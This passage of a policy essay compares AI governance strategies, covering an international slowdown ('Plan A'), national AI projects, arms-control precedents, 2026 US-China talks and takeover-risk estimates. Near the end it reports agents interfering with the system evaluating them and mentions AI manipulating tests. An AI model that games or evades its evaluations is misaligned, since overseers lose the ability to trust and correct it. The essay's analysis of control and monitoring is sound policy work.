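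After 2030, Plan A would also ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom. Daniel Kokotajlo has said the plan could still work without the ban and with much more private use. But without the ban, terrorists might eventually use open models to engineer a pandemic.

Neither strategy does much for people who already live under authoritarian rule. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, each country would give its AI its own values or leave the choice to companies and citizens. China's leaders could choose AI that was loyal to them, which by Forethought's reasoning would make them less dependent on soldiers and officials. An agreement to limit AI's capabilities wouldn't restrict whom it obeys. The aligned AI that Plan A would eventually put in charge of nuclear weapons could refuse to launch them for someone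 attempting a coup, but a government could still use other AI systems to repress its people.

### How far Plan A spreads power

Plan A's supporters want 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries to have roughly equal AI, instead of a few laboratories racing each other. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

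In the plan's scenario, countries other than the United States and China go from 12% of the world's compute before the deal to 45% in 2040. Their independence would still be limited, because either superpower would eventually be able to halt the chips remotely. They would also be what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

The rough equality between companies depends on the capability ceiling. A company with a quarter of the leader's compute would go through an intelligence explosion about three times more slowly, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much a compute shortage slows one. The company could keep up while the ceiling held, but it would fall behind quickly if the agreement collapsed.

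Alexander himself worries that governments might adopt the ban on open models but leave out the requirement to publish research. Another participant in the debate over the plan objected more broadly that every plan that shares power has a nearly identical version that doesn't, and that the governments in charge will prefer that version. Kokotajlo answered that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, is much better than one dictator. That is a fair defence of the plan's aim, but it doesn't explain why the strongest governments would keep sharing power once they no longer needed other countries' cooperation.

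### Countries without leading laboratories

Most countries have neither a leading AI laboratory nor an advanced chip factory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) studies places that host no frontier developer but have some influence through their markets and laws. These jurisdictions can't regulate a model while a company is building it, but they can set conditions for its use, as Australia planned to do after the Medicare breach. Leicht, whom the study cites, considers this influence marginal and warns that trying to use it to restrain frontier developers is now counterproductive. He also thinks that a misguided pursuit of sovereignty could leave these countries on a "permanent periphery".

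*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, recommends that such "bridge powers" build advanced AI together. It cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents, and urges countries to act before they become more dependent on the United States and China. A successful project would give its members more influence over any agreement, but without an agreement it would add another competitor to the race.

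Smaller countries could instead join an American-led group. Canada's Mark Carney reportedly accepted American leadership of the coalition that AI executives proposed at the G7. Members might get better access to AI and some say over the rules, but they would depend heavily on Washington. Under Plan A, smaller countries could bargain with both superpowers, and each might offer better terms to win their support. They would lose that advantage if Washington and Beijing agreed on the terms with each other first.

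## Is national development the most that politics will allow?

Advance monitoring would require the United States and China to sign an agreement that limits them both. Many supporters of national development don't expect that to happen, and think a well-run national or allied project is the most governments can realistically achieve. They claim that rival powers will not accept binding limits on a decisive technology before a disaster.

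A limit is binding if a government has promised to keep it and others can hold it to the promise, so a hotline or a joint declaration doesn't count. A technology is decisive if governments believe that whoever leads in it could dominate the rest. The claim allows for treaties after a catastrophe, which is why Leicht wants experts to have narrow measures ready for a crisis. Its supporters only have to show that, without a catastrophe, governments won't agree to limits before someone builds superintelligence, not that such an agreement is impossible.

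One clear case of rival great powers accepting limits they could check on a weapon they thought decisive, before it had caused a catastrophe, would count heavily against the claim. Today, a numerical limit on AI or a foreign inspector inside a leading American or Chinese laboratory would also be evidence against it. If leaders kept meeting for years and saying that AI worried them without ever agreeing on a number, that would support the claim. A fair test has to go by what governments believed when they signed. Otherwise a defender of the claim could dismiss any treaty by arguing that nobody would have limited a truly decisive technology.

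### The arms control record

| Agreement | Who accepted limits | Inspections | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for international atomic control (1946) | Nobody | An international body would have owned the dangerous plants | The Soviet Union rejected it and tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | Yes, for those states | Nine states have nuclear weapons today |
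| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All members, including the great powers | None | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| START treaties (1991–2026) | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Yes | Large cuts, then expiry without a replacement |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Mainly Iran | Yes | The United States withdrew in 2018 |

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and American officials proposed giving them up. Their advisers had considered a ban policed by inspectors and unanimously rejected it. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) stress that their reasons were political as well as technical. The advisers thought national rivalry would defeat any system that relied on inspection, so they wanted an international authority to own the dangerous activities. Bernard Baruch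 took to the United Nations an amended version that let America keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted America to destroy them first.

The two sides were deadlocked by the end of 1946, less than a year and a half after Hiroshima. This supports the ceiling claim, but it also gives reason to doubt that a disaster would make a treaty possible, since the destruction of two cities had not been enough. The comparison is loose, because the American government saw the bombings as the end of a war, not as an accident that might happen again at home.

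### Limits on other people

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was much more successful, partly because it required little of the strongest states. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons. In return for help with civilian nuclear power, the other members promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s.

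Emery-Xu and his co-authors call this the only multilateral approach to a powerful military technology with a strong precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to uphold the treaty even during the Cold War, because the tenth country to get a bomb would have changed the balance of power between them far less than the first. A similar pact on AI would have the United States and China keep advanced chips and models away from everyone else. It would reduce the number of competitors, but the two leaders could keep racing each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that such a pact would not be enough if the main danger comes from developing superintelligence at all.

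Under heavy sanctions, Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment in 2015 and let in inspectors, who repeatedly reported that it was keeping the limits. President Trump left the deal in 2018 anyway, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The deal had lost political support in Washington even though the inspections worked. Better monitoring equipment would not protect an AI agreement from a similar loss of support.

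Rivals find it fairly easy to agree on what a third country may not have, and Trump and Xi still share the interest behind both agreements. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that after their meeting in November 2026, Trump said both countries wanted to keep nuclear weapons from Iran.

### A ban without inspectors

In the Biological Weapons Convention, great powers gave up a whole class of weapons without a recent disaster to push them. Japan had killed large numbers of people in China with plague and other germs, but that was about thirty years earlier. The convention doesn't refute the ceiling claim, because the great powers didn't consider these weapons decisive. A biological attack might spread to the attacker's own people, and a country with hydrogen bombs already had a better deterrent. British analysts at the time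 thought germ weapons would add almost nothing to that deterrent.

The convention has no inspections because its members didn't think inspections could work. They signed anyway because they didn't expect a cheat to gain enough to threaten them. The Soviet Union then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, partly because inspectors might learn commercial secrets and details of its biodefence work. AI companies and armies would raise the same objection.

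Countries could easily copy earlier bans that had no inspections, but relying on such a ban for superintelligence would be dangerous because a country that complied could lose everything to one that didn't.

### Why the superpowers cut their missiles

The START treaties are the strongest evidence against the claim that national development is the most politics will allow. In them, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted binding, inspected limits on the most powerful weapons they had. New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket plant in Utah, and American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk. Inspectors at chip factories would do similar work.

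But these limits came late. START was signed in 1991, 42 years after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. By then each country could absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, so a few hundred more warheads would have made little difference. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think this is why the treaties were possible.

Nobody knows whether AI will reach such a point. It might, if developers learned to build aligned systems that were good enough for most purposes and extra capability brought only small gains. But if each improvement made the next one easier and superintelligence could disarm a rival, being ahead would keep getting more valuable until somebody won.

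New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. Trump wants a new one that includes China. Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) attributes China's reluctance to its smaller arsenal of a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. If all three cut their arsenals by the same percentage, China would still have only about one-eighth as many warheads as either of the others. An equal ceiling at China's present level would require the United States to scrap about 88% of its warheads. Proposals to slow AI face the same problem, because a country that is behind will rarely agree to freeze the gap and the leader will rarely agree to close it.

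### How much the record proves

Emery-Xu and his co-authors listed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers had restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

Two other treaties do not qualify, though they seem to. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned only the deployment of nuclear weapons in orbit, which is easier to monitor and reverse than their development, and few officials thought such weapons would be useful. The 1972 treaty on missile defences restricted a technology that barely worked, and the United States withdrew when the technology began to look workable.

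This is good evidence that limits of the kind Plan A needs would be new. It is weaker evidence that they can't happen, because few technologies have been both so powerful and so hard to replace. Suppose governments have had five real opportunities since 1945, each with the same chance of success. Even if that chance were 45%, all five would fail about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If there were twenty opportunities and all failed, the chance is unlikely to be above 14%. The count depends on what qualifies as an opportunity, and there is no agreed list.

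Emery-Xu and his co-authors don't think the record settles the matter either. They conclude that it is too early to tell whether a pact to keep others out, verified limits or an international monopoly would be most feasible for AI. They set a high bar for verified limits: inspectors would have to find cheating early enough for other states to stop it, even though they would be inspecting digital work that loses much of its military value once a rival has seen it. A government that lets a rival count its missiles still has the missiles, but if it shows the rival a cyberweapon, the rival can fix the weakness that the weapon exploits.

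### Rivals with a common enemy

One reply to this record is that it covers only rivals limiting weapons they meant to use against each other. Rivals have often worked together against a shared threat. Britain and the United States fought alongside Stalin against Germany. At the height of the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox. It supplied much of the vaccine, the United States paid for a large part of the campaign, and the disease was gone by 1980.

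Supporters of advance monitoring think an AI that escapes human control would be a threat of this kind, because it would have no reason to spare the country that built it.

The weakness of the comparison is that Germany and smallpox were already killing people, and neither was something that Washington or Moscow hoped to control. Superintelligence does not exist yet. The rivals' own laboratories would build it, and each government may expect to control its own version while fearing the other's. Even with smallpox, Soviet military scientists were producing the virus as a weapon while Soviet doctors helped to eradicate it. The reply works to the extent that leaders come to see loss of control as the bigger danger, and in 2026 the people building AI began to tell them that it is.

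### What the companies offered

In June, Anthropic called for leading laboratories to slow or pause together, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same terms and that there was some way to verify they had. In practice, both the United States and China would have to take part.

The offer was poorly received. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the offer and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected Anthropic of trying to use regulation against cheaper open models. OpenAI published its own framework that week, arguing that elected governments, not a single company, should decide the pace of development.

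A conditional offer commits a company to nothing until the condition is met, so Anthropic's words don't show how it would behave if China agreed. The condition doesn't show bad faith either, because a company that would rather stop, but only if its rivals did too, would make the same offer. Outsiders can learn more from what a company gives up while it waits.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but didn't ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option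 of pausing later rather than a pause now. The US government could fund such tools without committing itself to anything more, so its response will help test whether national development is the most that politics will allow. A refusal would suggest that the lack of reliable monitoring isn't the only obstacle.

The companies went further on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that rogue AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the replies that day. An hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, who had signed an open letter for a pause in 2023 but had not joined the industry's more recent appeals, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was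 correct but the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which was a real sacrifice if that was the reason.

Sacks answered that slowing down would let China catch up. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know the essay was an attempt to capture the regulators or an election-season stunt. Events in the months since have partly supported him. Both companies have kept releasing stronger models, though both have also agreed to let outside assessors in, as Amodei proposed, and OpenAI has suggested limits on capability.

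### What Amodei asked governments for

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the international agreements in Amodei's essay from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would set a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself.

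Amodei argued that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage and could be much safer. He compared this speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side with its deterrent. He also wrote that if democracies slowed down by themselves for longer than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.

The missile comparison is only partly right. The missile caps roughly equalised the two arsenals, whereas a speed limit would keep the leader ahead. Suppose China is nine months behind and both countries halve their pace. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs 18 months to close it. This would make the limit easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing, as with the warheads. A capability ceiling would have the opposite effect, since the country behind would eventually reach it too.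 Any agreement between the two countries would probably need elements of both a speed limit and a ceiling.

All these statements come from companies, but the claim that national development is the most politics will allow is about governments. Governments have often resisted AI rules because industry did, and after September they could no longer assume that industry would object, but the White House still wanted to stay ahead of China.

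### Three summits and a hotline

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. On 24 September, as the Washington talks began, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi urged safeguards the same day while Trump resisted them, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

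Two days later, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other of incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that officials held the dialogue's first session in September, as part of a round of trade talks shortly before the summit. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).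 Trump and Xi then discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether their officials also held a separate session.

| Commitment | What the governments have said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | It covers the risks and benefits of AI | China's public summary did not include the American agenda of testing and human control |
| Incident channel | Each side can quickly warn the other of a serious incident | Who staffs it, which incidents count and what the other side does after a warning |
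| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump says that he and Xi think they would be good to have | What the minimum is |
| Human control of military AI | Bessent says AI may not take major military action by itself | How either side would check |

None of these commitments has a numerical limit, an inspector or a penalty. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly filled the gaps in the incident channel. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. Trump said of the guardrails that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition".

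Governments can write a better alert system quickly. In September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a country to report any accident whose radiation could matter to another state, and the report must include the time, the place and the likely cause. The AI channel came before any comparable disaster, which counts a little against the claim that national development is the most that politics will allow. But it doesn't yet have the details that the Chernobyl convention had from the start.

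The promise about military AI builds on a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As Bessent describes it, the new promise covers all major military operations. Keeping a human involved in a decision to attack doesn't limit how capable the AI may be. According to AsiaOne, Bessent also told reporters that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

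### What China wants

Xi has asked for coordination more often than Trump has. On 19 November, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump said the same day that he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" (his term for AI) and would not allow them.

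China is also building its own institution. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. A month earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Each superpower is seeking partners for its own agenda, and neither group has adopted limits on how capable AI may become.

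Xi's words are therefore weak evidence that China would accept inspectors. A country that is behind has good reason to call for restraint, since restraint slows the leader more. It can also ask for strong rules without risk of being bound by them when the other side has already said it will not allow them. But dismissing Xi's words would be a mistake, because nobody has tested them with a specific offer.

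The Fudan analysts are doubtful about a pause and question Anthropic's motives. They note that a laboratory could claim to have stopped but carry on inside a private data centre, and that American companies are moving more of their AI onto classified military networks. They also expect AI to advance several generations while diplomats negotiate. Leicht makes the same argument from the other side of the rivalry. These objections are serious, and chip monitoring only partly answers them.

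Their further claim, that AI research is too spread out for any pause to cover it, is less convincing for the most capable systems. Tanner and her co-authors cite a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover about 90% of that computing power. Not all Chinese experts are so sceptical, either. Some helped to write the joint study of verification methods that the Safe AI Forum published in November.

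Berkowitz said in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment" as the American executives. If that is still true, American companies have moved further toward stopping than Chinese ones, while the Chinese president sounds more willing than the American one. An agreement would need both governments, and would be much easier to enforce if companies in both countries wanted it.

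### American public opinion

Politicians might accept limits because voters want them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, one of five surveys that Our World in Data compares, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

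These numbers weaken one argument that national development is the most politics will allow, namely that slowing AI down would be too politically risky for any American politician. Before the midterm elections, as Berkowitz reported, members of Congress were pressing the House speaker to keep them in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems.

But neither question mentioned China. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre, or oppose America slowing down first. Many people may also care more about prices or jobs when they vote. The polls show that a president would have political room to seek an agreement, but they give little evidence of how voters would respond if the president signed one.

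### Is the ceiling moving?

On a hopeful reading, political limits on AI policy began to loosen in 2026. In June Anthropic's rivals ignored or mocked its call for a joint slowdown, but by September their leaders were endorsing one. Trump went from wanting no change in September to favouring "minimum guardrails" in November. The two governments have also set up a dialogue within the past year, before any AI disaster.

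Arms control has started this way before. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Inspections on each other's soil came later still. Early talks let officials learn what the other side meant by its terms and whom to call. But if AI took the same nine years to go from a hotline to limits, the first limits would arrive in 2035. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal, so even if talks lead to limits, they could be too slow.

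The less hopeful reading is that talk has replaced limits. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls on China. On the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the text would not force countries to comply. The United States and Russia still had a treaty with numerical limits in January, but it had lapsed by the time they issued the declaration in November. If these governments let inspected limits lapse on weapons they have understood for decades, they may find it even harder to agree on limits for a technology they have only begun to discuss.

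The second reading fits the actions of 2026 better, and the first fits the statements. The claim that national development is the most that politics will allow is right about the present, since no government has accepted a binding limit on how capable its own AI may become in exchange for the same limit from a rival. The claim is much less secure as a forecast, because it rests on a few cases, most of them about weapons that their owners expected to control, and there is no earlier case in which the makers of a decisive technology asked their governments to slow them down.

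Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could staff the incident channel and define what counts as a reportable incident without revealing secrets or slowing any laboratory. If they don't manage even that over the next few meetings, they are probably not close to agreeing on inspectors.

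## When each strategy does better, and whether they can be combined

Even if American and Chinese leaders could win their own politicians' support for an agreement, they would still have to decide whether it would leave them better off. That depends largely on four estimates: how hard alignment is, how soon superintelligence could arrive, how much political will exists and how likely an agreement is to hold. Officials who agree about everything inspectors can see can still choose different strategies because their estimates differ.

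### Alignment difficulty and timing

A 2024 analysis uses the first two estimates to compare three strategies. Under strategic advantage, the United States, alone or with allies, takes control of its laboratories and races to build aligned AI first. Under cooperative development, regulated companies keep building AI, and the most careful of them use their lead to develop defences against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. A global moratorium stops frontier development until researchers know how to continue safely. Strategic advantage is a strong form of national development, and the moratorium resembles the MIRI agreement. Plan A combines features of cooperative development and a moratorium.

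The table simplifies the results. The columns show how long it will be until AI can replace a remote worker at any important task.

| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| **Moderately hard** | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
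| **Very hard** | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

If alignment is very hard, nobody can control what a race produces, so it hardly matters who wins. If alignment is easier but powerful AI is only a few years away, the main dangers are hostile states and terrorists, and a single project with a secure lead could keep the technology from them. If powerful AI is decades away, regulation and research have time to work even if alignment is very hard, and an early race would speed up AI for little benefit. But if timelines are extremely short, a moratorium becomes more attractive even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

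If superintelligence could arrive around 2030, as the AI Futures Project's scenario assumes, the left-hand column matters most. There, the choice between strategic advantage and a moratorium depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows.

The analysis assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no other reason to prefer one. In practice, shorter timelines strengthen the case for a moratorium but also make it harder to arrange, because they leave less time to negotiate.

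A government that has to choose before it knows how hard alignment is should also consider how easily it could change strategy later. It could switch from cooperative development to either of the other two strategies. Switching away from strategic advantage is much harder, because an arms race destroys the trust that an agreement would need.

### MIRI's four scenarios

MIRI's Technical Governance Team considers the 2024 analysis one of the two earlier works most like its own, but reaches a much firmer conclusion in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). It wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the equipment, laws and institutions they would need to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. It then expects them to use the switch and halt, possibly for decades. The team rates the risks of this path and three others:

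| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

MIRI finds only global monitoring acceptable. It rates the risk of misuse under a national project as low because few people would have access to the AI. But it lists seven things the project would have to get right, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, aligning the AI and preventing a power grab at home. If the project had a 90% chance of managing each one, and the seven were independent, it would have about a 48% chance of managing them all.

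MIRI doubts that light regulation can last, because governments will step in once AI becomes important to their armies and economies. It is also pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, since biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. The sabotage scenario, which resembles MAIM, stays stable only while rivals can see and disrupt each other's projects.

These ratings describe each scenario after the world has reached it. MIRI acknowledges that a halt would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy, but the four ratings don't reflect either drawback. A government also needs to know its chance of achieving a halt and what happens if it tries and fails.

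### Greenblatt's ranking by political will

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who later co-wrote Plan A, ranked plans by how much political will there was to reduce the risk from AI. Plan D, the lowest, is roughly today's world, where perhaps ten people in each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A, the highest, is a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* summarises his tentative estimates of the risk of an AI takeover, which are about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. Political will reduces the risk partly by giving developers time to apply technical safety work.

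The plans between these two are forms of national development. In the July 2026 version that Zvi lists, Plan B is for the United States to sabotage rival projects to gain time, and Plan C is for the leader to use its lead to work on safety. If Greenblatt's ranking is right, a government that can't get Plan A has better options than racing at full speed.

### Where the comparisons conflict

MIRI and the 2024 analysis agree on which strategy is better if alignment is very hard and superintelligence is near, but they disagree if alignment is easier. The analysis would then often favour strategic advantage, whereas MIRI's objections to a national project include the risks of war and dictatorship, which good alignment doesn't prevent.

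MIRI and Greenblatt disagree about whether AI can safely keep improving under an agreement. For his 7% figure, Greenblatt assumes developers get useful alignment work out of increasingly capable AI. MIRI's Nate Soares, quoted by Zvi, expects people who work with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to back off, but that people would push ahead anyway.

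Greenblatt's figures are also narrower than the other two comparisons because they cover only AI takeover. A national project that prevented terrorism but started a war could look good or bad depending on which outcomes the comparison includes.

### A break-even example

None of the three comparisons works out how likely an agreement must be to hold before it is worth attempting. The following numbers are invented:

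- Under national development, the risk of catastrophe is 30%.
- Under an agreement that holds, it is 10%.
- Under an agreement that collapses, it is 35%.

If *h* is the chance that the agreement holds, the overall risk with an agreement is

*h* × 10% + (1 − *h*) × 35%.

This equals 30% when *h* is 20%, so the agreement is worth attempting if its chance of holding is higher than that. The threshold is low because a collapse adds only five percentage points of risk, while success removes twenty. Changing one number at a time moves it a long way:

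| Change | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Risk if the agreement holds rises from 10% to 25% | 50% |
| Risk after a collapse rises from 35% to 60% | 60% |
| Risk under national development falls from 30% to 15% | 80% |

The AI Futures Project gives Plan A roughly a 52% chance of lasting ten years without collapse or serious damage. That is high enough for the first row, barely high enough for the second, and too low for the other two. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will see little risk in national development and therefore demand a very reliable agreement. Someone worried about the chips that accumulate during an agreement will also demand a very reliable one, because they will expect a collapse to leave the world in greater danger.

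The risks also depend on how well people carry out each strategy. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from AI is not fixed, because it depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. A national project that used its whole lead to work on safety might by itself cut the risk from 30% to 15%.

### Estimates from Plan A's team

A member of Plan A's team gives personal estimates in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. They measure the chance of a "great future", so higher is better:

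| Path | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A well | 95% |
| Ten-year slowdown that simply caps compute | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

The simple cap does much worse because it slows safety research as well as work on capability. Plan A relies on capable AI to do much of the safety research, and on being able to choose safer designs that need more compute. Timing matters too, since safety research on one kind of AI may not apply to the next. If the world had paused for years before researchers invented the transformer, much of the safety work from that pause might now be useless. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* therefore argues that a good five-year slowdown could reduce the danger far more than a poor ten-year one, and that a poor one could be worse than none. It might use up political support and the leader's advantage while the world's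 stock of chips grew.

These estimates make a well-run deal look worth trying even on harsh assumptions. Suppose a collapsed deal left no chance of a great future. A deal that follows Plan A well would still beat no slowdown if it had more than a 21% chance of holding (20 / 95), but a simple cap would need more than 40% (20 / 50). A co-author puts the chance of a breakdown or serious decline at about 50% over ten years, and the team member puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal or forcing its members to act at about 20%. If those dangers are independent, a deal has a 40% chance of escaping both, which is well above the threshold for the well-run deal and exactly the break-even point for the simple cap.

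Greenblatt is less worried about the quality of implementation. Zvi quotes him as saying that Plan A is reasonably robust to partial or worse implementation, because verification and strong transparency accomplish a lot on their own. On his takeover estimates, a deal with a 48% chance of failure carries less takeover risk than Plan D, unless its collapse would push that risk above 86%.

Both sets of numbers come from people who recommend Plan A and are pessimistic about the alternative. If the chance of a great future without a slowdown were 80% instead of 20%, even the well-run deal would need at least an 84% chance of holding under the same harsh assumption.

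### Building the tools during a race

A government doesn't have to commit permanently to one strategy. The least disruptive way to combine them is to continue national development while building the off switch. MIRI argues that people who doubt that misalignment is dangerous should also want an off switch, since the ability to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism and instability.

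The United States could install the monitoring equipment in its own data centres first. Its engineers would learn what fails, and its regulators could use the results to supervise American companies. When the United States later asked China to accept the same equipment, it could give Chinese engineers a working system to take apart.

The project would also need a rule for when to stop. MIRI's open questions include how a national project could recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous, and how anyone could measure its lead. Without answers, the project might build an off switch but not know when to use it.

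Amodei's September essay also sets out a staged plan. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes its three levels as action inside companies, then among companies and governments, and finally across the world, including China. Wagman, an AI policy specialist at Harvard, thinks the last level is by far the hardest and may determine whether the first two can work. American laboratories are unlikely to hold back for long if Chinese ones do not.

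### Triggers agreed in advance

Wagman proposes that the two countries negotiate when to slow AI development rather than how fast it should go. They would agree on warning signs, and developers would slow or pause specified steps if those signs showed that danger was outpacing safeguards. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in compute use. The countries wouldn't need to agree about privacy, censorship or military AI, only that neither wants to lose control.

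According to Zvi, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has suggested triggers that are easier to recognise, such as a super-pandemic, unemployment above 25% and an incident involving killer robots. If enough of these happened within a set time, people would become much more open to a slowdown or pause. People worried about superintelligence expect the triggers to occur and sceptics don't, so both could accept the deal. The side that turned out to be right would then have a stronger claim to set policy.

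Buterin's triggers are harder to dispute but may come too late, because an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few data centres while most people still had jobs. Wagman's triggers would come earlier, but they are matters of degree, and some may already be present. Wagman notes that in July's Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. A usable trigger would have to specify how many such attempts are needed, or how sophisticated they must be, and who would count them.

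A trigger for stopping AI work would also have to allow for slow governments. Suppose they need eight months to confirm a warning and stop the work, and everyone agrees on the length of task at which AI becomes dangerous. At Anthropic's pace of one doubling every four months, the length of task AI can handle would quadruple in that time, so governments would have to set the trigger at a quarter of the dangerous length. If faster research cut the doubling time to two months, they would have to set it at a sixteenth. A trigger that low would go off while AI still looked fairly harmless, when leaders would be most tempted to ignore it.

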